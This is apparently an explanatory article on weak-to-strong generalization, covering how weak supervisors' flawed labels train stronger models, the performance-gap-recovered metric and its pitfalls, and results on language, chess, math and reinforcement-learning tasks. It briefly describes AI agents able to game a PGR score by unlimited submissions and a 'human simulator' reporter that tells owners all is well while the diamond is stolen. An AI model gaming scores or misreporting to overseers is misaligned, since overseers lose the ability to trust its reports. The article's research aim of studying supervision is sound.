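# Weak-to-strong generalization: whether a weaker model can elicit the full capabilities of a stronger one

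## The problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine learning model learns a task only from the flawed answers of a less capable model, and often still outperforms that model. Researchers at OpenAI described it in December 2023. They wanted a stand-in for the problem of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which nobody could study directly. The less capable party, whether a model or a person, is the weak supervisor (many papers say "teacher"), and the more capable model that learns from it is the strong student.

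### How developers train language models

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, code and other subjects people write about, but it does not carry out any particular task by default. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller set of examples, which the developer chooses to bring out a particular behaviour.

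In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, each example comes with a label, the answer the model is trained to predict. A hard label gives a single answer, such as "positive" for a movie review. A soft label gives a probability for each answer, such as 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, which preserves the supervisor's uncertainty. Researchers call the correct labels ground truth. Weak labels are a weak supervisor's predictions, used in place of ground truth.

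Much of what people want from an assistant has no single correct answer to write down in advance. Developers therefore ask people to rate or compare responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give responses with high predicted ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the experiment, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call RLHF a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT.

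### When the supervisor cannot judge the output

RLHF uses human judgement in the form of ratings, so its results depend on the quality of those ratings. If raters cannot see a certain flaw in a program, they will rate the flawed program as highly as a sound one. The reward model will then learn to score the two alike, and reinforcement learning will not discourage the flaw. If the flawed program looks neater, training will encourage the flaw. Collecting more ratings does not help, because averaging removes random errors but not an error that raters make every time.

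In the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns illustrated the problem with two programs. The first doubles the number 2 and prints 4. If an assistant gets this wrong, the person who asked for it can tell. The second is too complicated for anyone to follow. The paper by Burns and colleagues gives the example of a million lines of such code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Burns and colleagues claim only that nobody knows how a model would behave on outputs its supervisors could not assess, not that RLHF must fail at that point.

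A large-scale case of this problem arose in mathematics on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased internal model. The release contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some of the proofs came with a formalization, a translation into the programming language Lean that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had one. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

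A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. Another senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Reliable verdicts on these outputs are slow and scarce, which is enough to make supervision a problem even though the episode does not establish that the model surpasses mathematicians across their subject. If OpenAI had needed expert ratings of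 all 722 to train a reward model, many would have been guesses.

Mathematics is also a favourable field because Lean can do part of the checking, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. On October 26 OpenAI claimed a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes how five physicists reviewed it. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test was slightly too weak to establish the claim, so the reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. A critic objects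 in the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof. Lean cannot settle that dispute, which is about what the theorem should say.

### What a student could learn from flawed labels

Suppose a weak supervisor labels programs as safe or unsafe and always overlooks one kind of flaw. A strong student trained on these labels might learn to recognize safe programs, as the supervisor intended, or it might learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones. Both rules fit the correct labels, but only the second also fits the mistaken ones.

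The training objective points in the same direction. For a yes-or-no question the usual loss on a single example is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label (0 or 1 if hard, anything between if soft) and p is the probability that the student gives to "yes". Training tries to make L small, and L is smallest when p equals y. A student that reproduced every weak label, wrong ones included, would therefore have the best possible score on its training data. Burns and colleagues state the worry in these terms: the strong model could simply imitate the supervisor's errors, because that is what the training asks of it.

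Earlier theoretical work had described a version of this problem that can arise even when every label is correct. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, called it eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners can see only through a camera. The owners train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the system knows, using cases where they already know the answers. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts the system's own information into words. Another, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that all is well. The two give the same answer in every case where the owners could see the truth,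 so even a training set with no mistakes cannot distinguish them. Weak labels make the problem harder, because each mistake in them is evidence for the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even under worst-case assumptions. Burns and colleagues have the more modest aim of measuring which outcome ordinary training produces, and they present their experiment as a general way to study such problems empirically.

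In the experiment, researchers can check whether the strong model generalized correctly because they have the correct answers. An audience member at Burns's talk asked how anyone would know in real use, without correct answers to test against. Burns suggested measuring how much predictions differ among the ways of generalizing that fit the labels. If they differ greatly, nobody should trust the one that training happened to produce. He described this as mostly future work.

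### Eliciting an ability instead of teaching it

Pretraining is a reason to hope that weak supervision can work. A network that starts from random weights gets all its information about a task from the labels, so it has no basis for correcting a consistent mistake in them. A strong pretrained model may already have the relevant ability. Burns and colleagues argue that if a model can write complicated code, it should intuitively also be able to detect whether that code follows the user's instructions. The weak supervisor would then only have to elicit this ability, meaning get the model to use it, rather than teach it.

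Ten thousand yes-or-no labels carry at most 10,000 bits of information, as much as 1,250 characters of plain text, which is too little to teach programming. But picking one concept out of a million that a model already represents takes only about 20 bits. Even poor labels can provide that much. The weak supervisor in Burns's example was right a little over 60% of the time. If the classes are balanced and errors are random, a label that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits, so ten thousand of them carry nearly 300.

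The argument assumes that the supervisor's errors are random, but a weak supervisor fails on hard examples or on those with some misleading feature. If the student also represents "what this supervisor would say", training on these mistakes helps to select that concept instead of the intended one. The argument also assumes that a model able to produce good work has a usable representation of what makes it good. This is plausible for code and much else, but Burns and colleagues offer it as an intuition, and a supervisor cannot elicit an ability the model lacks.

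Training a student model on a teacher's labels was already common in 2023, but the student was usually not much more capable than the teacher. Burns and colleagues cite two exceptions in which the student was at least as capable. Those students started from random weights and also had access to ground truth, so neither study tested whether weak labels alone could elicit what a strong model had learned in pretraining.

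### How this differs from scalable oversight

Another line of research, scalable oversight, addresses the same problem by helping people judge better. For example, a model might critique another model's output or help break a hard problem into parts that a person can check. These methods usually rely on some helpful structure in the task, for instance that it can be split into parts or that a good answer is easier to recognize than to produce. The stronger tests that the physicists wrote for the Yang–Mills proof are broadly an example of scalable oversight, because they improved the verdict itself.

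Research on weak-to-strong generalization starts with the judgements supervisors can give and studies what a student model learns from them. In the manuscript example, the question would be whether a model fine-tuned on mathematicians' error-prone judgements of proofs could correctly judge proofs that the mathematicians cannot. The two approaches are complementary, because better oversight leaves fewer errors in the labels and generalization has to cover the cases oversight cannot reach. Burns and colleagues add that their experiment can be used to compare the two. They note that it resembles "sandwiching", an earlier proposal for measuring progress in scalable oversight, which uses less and more capable people where their experiment uses models.

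### From an untestable question to an experiment

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 because it believed AI vastly smarter than people could arrive within ten years. The team's first paper appeared on December 14 of that year, along with a summary for general readers, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). The paper addressed how weak supervisors can control models much smarter than they are. As Burns said in his talk, nobody could test this because the models did not exist, and even if they had, nobody would have known how to measure whether they were aligned. Earlier research had either approached the problem through theory and toy examples or studied people supervising the models of the time, whose work people could still mostly assess.

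The team studied the problem with existing models, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one, the student, in place of the superhuman system. For example, they could test whether a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, can supervise GPT-4. Researchers know the correct answers but withhold them from the student during training. They then use those answers to measure how much of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the large model's full ability the student closes. Burns said that aligning GPT-4 as well as OpenAI then could, with only GPT-2 as supervisor, would be a huge milestone but wouldn't solve the whole problem. The paper acknowledges that one weakness of the analogy is that a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

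The substitution also made the research cheap, because researchers can use any pair of models and any task with known answers, and they don't have to recruit human raters. OpenAI released its code with the paper and announced $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman systems, so that groups without access to GPT-4 could run the experiment on their own models.

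## Setting up the experiment and measuring the gap recovered

The experiment needs three fine-tuned models. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth to make the weak supervisor, then fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, only on the supervisor's labels. They also fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on ground truth, and its score is the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues take this ceiling to represent the strong model's full knowledge of the task. The researchers score all three models on a test set that none of them trained on.

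### Choosing a task and a pair of models

A task here is a dataset with known answers and a way to score predictions. Burns and colleagues used 22 public language datasets, a collection of chess puzzles, and the human comparisons of responses that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They turned every language dataset into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and asking whether that answer is correct. They kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, so random guessing scores 50%.

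The weak and strong models have to differ enough in performance to leave a gap to measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one. They chose this pair because the performance gap was substantial, a fine-tuning run took less than two hours, and the small model did better than chance on their tasks. If it had performed at chance, its labels would have contained no information about the answer.

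Some tasks are too easy or too hard for a given pair of models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It excluded four of its 25 datasets because all three models were almost perfect on them. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), strong models fine-tuned on ground truth reached only 7.4% and 12.6% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a student that recovered the whole gap there would still get most problems wrong.

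A wide gap between the models is closer to the case of a person supervising a vastly superhuman system, but a narrower gap may be closer to what developers will need to bridge first. Burns and colleagues suggest, as an example, that developers might have to bridge no more than a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. Testing several pairs of models is better than testing one, because the trend across gaps is part of the result.

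### Splitting the data

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half. The supervisor trains on one half with ground-truth labels and then labels the other half for the student. If the supervisor labelled its own training examples, it could repeat memorized answers, and its labels would be more accurate than those it could produce for new examples.

The same leak can occur between related examples. Suppose one half pairs the question "Which planet is the largest?" with "Jupiter" and the other half pairs it with "Saturn". A supervisor that has learned Jupiter is correct can reject Saturn without knowing any astronomy. Burns and colleagues therefore kept all examples that share a question or a premise in the same half. The test set should also share no questions or premises with the training data, since a student that has seen a question in training has an advantage when judging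 its other candidate answers.

For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student, and 5,000 for testing. EleutherAI added a fourth split, a validation set with weak labels, to decide when to stop training the student. Wen and colleagues added a second test set from a different source to see whether gains carry over to unfamiliar data.

### Soft or hard labels

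For yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the student on soft labels, which give the supervisor's probability of "yes" instead of a hard yes or no. This reduces the effect of mistakes the supervisor was unsure about. With the usual loss, each label pushes the student's raw output (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to y − p, the label minus the student's current probability of "yes". Suppose the right answer is "no", the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, and the supervisor wrongly gives it 0.55. The soft label pushes the student towards "yes" with a strength of 0.35 and stops pushing once the student reaches 0.55, whereas a hard "yes" pushes with a strength of 0.8 and continues to push, more and more weakly, as the student approaches 1.

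Hard labels suit tasks with many possible answers. In the chess experiment, the student had to write out a move, and the label was the single move the supervisor considered most likely. Hard labels are also closer to what people usually provide, which is a verdict rather than a calibrated probability. Burns and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between hard and soft labels, so the choice rests only on these arguments.

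### Training the student and the ceiling

Burns and colleagues turned a language model into a classifier by replacing its final layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one with two outputs. They initialized the new layer with the old layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The student then trains on the weak labels with the ordinary loss. The ceiling model should train by the same method, and preferably on the same examples, so that only the labels differ.

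An epoch is one pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs on the language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modelling, and EleutherAI trained for three. Extra epochs on ground truth tend to raise the ceiling, at least for a while, but extra epochs on weak labels may make the student worse by teaching it its supervisor's mistakes. A later section covers this form of overfitting.

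The stopping rule determines which version of the student to keep. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training based on the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels. On chess and reward modelling, they trained for a fixed number of epochs without stopping early. Neither rule requires access to ground truth.

### Accuracy or ROC AUC

Accuracy is the share of test examples a model gets right. For a yes-or-no task, it depends on a threshold, usually a probability of 0.5. EleutherAI instead used ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

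ROC AUC has an advantage over accuracy when the supervisor labels too many examples "yes". The student may learn this bias and still rank the examples well, in which case its accuracy would fall but its ROC AUC would not. But anyone using the classifier must set a threshold, and without ground truth they may be unable to find a good one, so accuracy is closer to the performance they would get in use. Values of the gap recovered are not comparable between the two metrics.

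### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. It is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor, and above 1 if the student beats the ceiling.

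In one experiment with image classifiers, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, as the weak supervisor. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels: a ResNet-50 and a larger, more capable ViT-B/8. AlexNet had already learned the task, so it needed no further training. It labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The researchers froze each DINO model and trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal features as input. They tested on 10,000 other images.

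| Student | Weak supervisor | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | Points gained | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 42% |

For the ResNet-50, PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. For the ViT-B/8, it is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. The ViT-B/8 student gained almost twice as many points, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. It is still the better choice for anyone who needs a classifier, although weak supervision left more of its ability unused. It finished 10.7 points short of its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the ResNet-50.

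PGR alone doesn't show this difference, so the raw scores need to appear with it. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a study of mathematical and other reasoning tasks, relies on test accuracy instead in its main text, on the grounds that differences in PGR between weak supervisors gave no meaningful insight.

A positive PGR also shows less than it may seem to. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn from several supervisors at once. It distinguishes beating the combined labels the student trained on, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels. None of these implies another, so a paper with several supervisors has to state which baseline it uses.

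### Small gaps and noise

PGR is a ratio, so a small denominator magnifies every error in the scores. For example, if the supervisor scores 80%, the student 81% and the ceiling 82%, PGR is 0.5, and a one-point change in the student's score moves it to 0 or 1. If the supervisor instead scores 62% and the student 72%, with the same ceiling, PGR is again 0.5, but a one-point change moves it only to 0.45 or 0.55. A one-point change in score is ordinary, since the standard error of an 81% accuracy on a test set of 1,000 questions is about 1.2 points.

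In the image experiment, with 10,000 test images, the standard error of each student's accuracy is about half a percentage point. That amounts to 7 percentage points of PGR for the ResNet-50 and less than 3 for the ViT-B/8. Errors in the supervisor's score and the ceiling add to this, though some of the error cancels because all three models are tested on the same images. A simple way to account for both is to resample the test images many times and recompute all three scores, and then PGR, on each sample. Resampling does not capture variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training with different random seeds.

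Average PGR can mislead for the same reason. If a task has a gap of one point and the student falls three points below its supervisor, the PGR is −3, enough to cancel a PGR of 0.5 on each of six other tasks. Burns and colleagues report medians across their language tasks, which limit the influence of such cases.

PGR doesn't make sense when the ceiling is below the supervisor. With a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling at 78% and a student at 77% (again invented), the formula gives −3 / −2 = 1.5, a high score for a student that did worse than both. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* treats PGR as invalid when the supervisor beats the ceiling, and some cells in its results table have a dash instead of a number.

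### A ceiling that is too low

The strong ceiling is only as good as the training that produced it. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, a student 70% and a well-trained ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.5. If poor training leaves the ceiling model at 75%, PGR rises to 0.67 although the student is no better. (These numbers are invented too.)

On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained on ground truth averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth averaged 82%. A study that fully fine-tuned its student but used a probe for its ceiling would therefore greatly overstate the recovery. More labelled images might well have raised the ceilings in the image experiment too, since 40,000 images are only about 40 per class.

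Any improvement to the student's training that does not depend on the labels should also be made to the ceiling model's training. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-modelling students extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, they gave the ceiling model the same training before computing PGR.

Students sometimes exceed the ceiling, which suggests that the ceiling was not the limit of the model's ability. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on weak labels for chess puzzles, using only the labels that a filter classified as reliable. It solved 44.1% of the test puzzles, against 39.9% for a copy trained on ground truth for an equal number of puzzles. Another copy, trained on ground truth for the puzzles the filter had picked, reached 43.6%, so most of the student's apparent advantage over ground truth came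 from the choice of puzzles.

When the training and test data come from different sources, the ceiling can be a strong model trained on ground truth from either source. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares methods for training reward models on one set of preferences and testing them on another. With the best method, students finished on average 5.45 points below a strong model trained on ground truth from the test source. A strong model trained on ground truth from the students' own source finished 5.22 points below that same model. Only about 0.2 points of the students' shortfall therefore came from the weakness of the labels, and the rest came from the change of data.

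### Tuning on ground truth

Researchers can easily use the correct answers to choose a learning rate, a method or a stopping point, which a real supervisor could not do. Burns and colleagues measured how much this helps when choosing a stopping point. On the language tasks, keeping the version of the student with the best ground-truth accuracy raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. They call this use of ground truth "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

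Repeated testing during development gives the same advantage but is harder to notice. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against ground truth many times while working on their methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. Developing a method on some tasks and applying it unchanged to others imitates real use fairly well, because developers will always have some problems with known answers to practise on. Wen and colleagues hid the labels from the AI agents they had set to work on the problem, but let the agents submit predictions for a PGR score an unlimited number of times, which made it possible to game the score.

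Some ground truth may be unavoidable. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors, the students and all the unlabelled data are identical and only the correct answers differ. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other, and no procedure can distinguish the two without correct labels. Their proof concerns simple linear students, but EleutherAI came to a similar view from its experiments, that even if a model generalizes as intended, someone has to verify this with a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

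### What the student could do unaided

PGR measures improvement over the weak supervisor's score, not over what the strong model could do before training on weak labels. If the strong model can already do the task when prompted, PGR counts that existing ability as a gain from the weak labels. The remedy is a zero-shot baseline, which is the strong model's score when prompted with the question, without training or worked examples.

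Uzunoğlu and colleagues report such a baseline on general-knowledge questions, with OLMo2-1B as supervisor and OLMo2-13B as student. The supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on weak labels and 81.2% after training on ground truth. The usual formula gives a PGR of 31.6 / 38.1, or about 83%, but the student's score before fine-tuning already corresponds to a PGR of about 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use a measure they call recovery, which starts from the student's score before fine-tuning and gives (74.7 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8), or about 12%.

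The supervisor in this example was not fine-tuned either, which makes the gap wider than in the standard procedure. This explains little of the result, because fine-tuning the small model on ground truth raised its score to only 49.6%. With that score as the baseline, the untrained student would still have a PGR of about 77%.

Fine-tuning on weak labels can make a model worse. Burns and colleagues found that some student models with much weaker supervisors did worse on chess than the same model without fine-tuning. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, so their scores without fine-tuning were hard to beat.

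A zero-shot score can also be too low, because a careless prompt may not bring out an ability the model has. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports notably poor zero-shot results for Llama 2 70B on two reasoning datasets and attributes them to the model not having fully realized its abilities before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using a prompt that others had already optimized for pretrained models.

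Another baseline is the strong model fine-tuned directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor, which in the standard procedure cover half of the dataset. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines the outperforming ratio as the error of this model divided by the error of the student trained on weak labels, where error means the excess over the unavoidable minimum. If the ratio is below 1, training directly on the correct labels gives a better model for less computation, and the weak supervisor served no practical purpose. The experiment can still be informative as a model of human supervision, because a person's judgement is not a dataset that researchers could train the student on instead.

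### What to report

A trustworthy account of an experiment should state:

- the scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling beside every PGR, with the metric and the score for guessing;
- the size of each data split, and how the researchers kept related examples together;
- whether the weak labels were soft or hard, and the number of epochs and stopping rule for both student and ceiling;
- which examples the ceiling model trained on, and by what method;
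- every choice the researchers made with the help of ground truth, and which tasks and models they held out;
- the strong model's score with a good prompt and no training, and its score after fine-tuning on the supervisor's own labelled data;
- the uncertainty from both the test sample and the training runs, and how any average treats tasks with a tiny or negative gap.

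## How much plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovers

Plain fine-tuning, which papers often call "naive", means training the student on weak labels with the ordinary loss and no further technique. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap it recovers, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned a roughly ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

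| Task | PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (yes-or-no questions) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles (choosing the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| ChatGPT comparisons (predicting which response raters preferred) | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

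### Language datasets

The language figures are medians across the 22 datasets for each pair of models. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it, but their results section gives a median of only about 25% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. The two figures may refer to different supervisors, since "GPT-2-level" describes a capability and the series does not include GPT-2 itself. A PGR quoted from this work therefore needs the pair of models named with it. The median also hides some datasets on which larger models did worse even with ground truth, so weak labels were not the only obstacle there.

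EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a performance gap to measure. If positive and negative results were equally likely on each dataset, all 21 would be positive about once in two million attempts. OpenAI's experiment used two models from the same family. EleutherAI's supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, and student, Llama 3 8B, came from different developers, so the effect does not depend on that similarity.

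The replication supports the direction of the effect more firmly than its size, which varied strongly between datasets. EleutherAI's default training also added a confidence loss term (covered in a later section), so the main result may not come from plain fine-tuning. The term probably made little difference, because a direct comparison of training with and without it gave only weak evidence that it helps at this scale.

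None of the changes EleutherAI tried consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. But many students still performed worse than the same model trained on ground truth. Ground-truth training either elicited more from the model or taught it something new, and the experiment cannot show which.

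### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A few-shot prompt puts several worked examples before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Burns and colleagues compared such prompts with fine-tuning on seven of the language datasets. Prompting with five correctly answered examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest models, but smaller models did poorly.

When the prompt used weak labels as its answers, accuracy was lower than with correct answers, and it improved with better supervisors. Prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, but about as well or better for the largest. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

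Five weak labels are very little supervision. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, only about one prompt in six will have five correct labels. Yet a large model prompted with five weak labels could do as well as one fine-tuned on a whole set of them. This is good evidence that the labels mostly identified a task the model could already do. A high PGR on these datasets is therefore less impressive, because the ability was easy to elicit.

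Burns and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included many of these tasks in some form, such as science questions on online forums. They expect this to help prompting more than fine-tuning, but did not test it. Their image experiment avoids part of the problem because the DINO models were pretrained without classification labels.

### Chess puzzles

With the smallest supervisors, larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, partly because larger models have higher ceilings. But the students' accuracy also flattened and may have declined at the largest sizes.

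Pretraining helps explain why some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included chess games between players rated at least 1800, a strong club level, and the models' zero-shot accuracy on the puzzles improved with size. Copying a weak supervisor's moves could therefore reduce a large model's accuracy more than a small one's.

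In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues found that models also had difficulty when fine-tuned on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than untrained models, or slightly worse. A human supervisor who can solve only the easy cases might run into the same limit, even with careful labels.

### Written solutions and sequences of actions

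Later studies trained the student to imitate whole solutions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used small Qwen2.5 models as supervisors, after they had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. The supervisors wrote one solution to each training problem, and the student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the full text. The student scored 60.2% on the MATH500 benchmark of competition problems before this training. The ceiling, the same model after reinforcement learning with correct answers, scored 80.2%.

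The last column below measures recovery from the student's own untrained score, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Solutions used | Student's score | PGR | Recovery from untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.2% | All | 52.0% | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B | 32.2% | Correct answers only | 69.2% | 77% | 45% |
| 1.5B | 59.0% | All | 71.2% | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B | 59.0% | Correct answers only | 79.0% | 94% | 94% |
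| 1.5B | 59.0% | Wrong answers only | 70.2% | 53% | 50% |

The abstract reports a recovery of close to 94%, but that figure depends on discarding every solution with a wrong final answer, which requires ground-truth answers. Weak supervision alone recovered 58% with the 1.5B supervisor. With the 0.5B supervisor, the PGR was 41%, which on its own would look like a success, but the student scored 8.2 points lower than the untrained model.

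The student trained only on solutions with wrong answers did almost as well as the one trained on all the solutions, so it seems to have learned how to work through problems more than it learned the answers. Supporting this reading, a student supervised by a 1.5B model with reasoning training scored 71.2%, while one supervised by a 32B model without that training scored 67.2%. In one example, the student kept the supervisor's structured approach, corrected its arithmetic and wrote a solution about three times as long as before training.

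Two features of the design make the PGR figures harder to interpret. The ceiling model was trained by reinforcement learning and the student by imitation, so the gap between them reflects the training method as well as label quality. The supervisors and the choice of training problems also came from the same earlier project, so the supervisors had probably been trained on some of the problems they later solved for the student. That would make their solutions better than the ones they would produce for new problems.

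Some of the other results are too noisy to interpret. For a 14B student with a 7B supervisor, the gap between supervisor and ceiling on MATH500 was only 2.8 points. The paper lists what appears to be the same student at 80.0% in one table and 78.8% in another, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 79% or 36%. On a set of 40 competition problems, a filtered student recovered 117% of the gap because it solved two more problems than the ceiling model.

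In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), the student, Llama 3 8B, learned from a weak model's trajectories, the sequences of actions that model took while attempting interactive tasks. The student scored higher than the weak model on all three tasks, but it recovered at most 39.4% of the performance gap between the weak model and a ceiling model trained on expert trajectories.

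Imitating a supervisor more closely can remove the student's advantage over the supervisor. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 model with about 4 billion parameters to supervise one with about 8 billion on mathematics and logic puzzles. In one of their baselines, the student writes its own solution, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the supervisor's at every step. The student improved quickly, then levelled off near the supervisor's performance. These probabilities describe the supervisor in far more detail than a single written solution does, which may be why the student gained so little over the supervisor.

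With their own method, the student does outperform the supervisor, but the method needs a program that checks the answers. The checker determines what the student should learn, and the weak model only strengthens some of the updates. With the weak model's help, the student reached the supervisor's level in 33–67% fewer updates than with the checker alone. This usefully shortens training, but it does not show what weak labels can elicit on their own, because the checker supplies ground truth.

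### Reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards

Reinforcement learning might be less vulnerable to the supervisor's mistakes, because the student tries its own solutions and the supervisor only has to reward them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested how many wrong rewards the method can tolerate (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026). A program rewarded each solution whose final answer matched an answer key. The researchers corrupted part of the key by replacing correct answers with the model's most common wrong answers, so training reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make.

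Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the training answers corrupted as they did with all of them correct. Qwen2.5 models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% corrupted. Llama models got worse in those subjects once half of the answers were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph problems. In mathematics, Llama's rewards during training were almost the same whether the answers were correct or corrupted, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

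The difference seems to come from what a model has learned beforehand. Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on written reasoning with verified answers. After that, it improved even with 70% of the answer key corrupted. This fix requires good data from elsewhere in addition to the weak supervision.

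These experiments did not use a weaker model as supervisor and provide no PGR. The researchers also corrupted answers at random, whereas a real supervisor's mistakes tend to follow patterns. Tolerating 70% random corruption therefore does not mean that a supervisor who is wrong 70% of the time would be good enough.

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. If a model improves with random rewards, the improvement cannot come from information in the labels. An experiment with weak rewards should therefore include a run with random rewards as a control.

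Rewards computed from the model's own outputs did worse. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's answers helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Rewarding the model's certainty led to collapse in every setting.

### Why reward models recover so little

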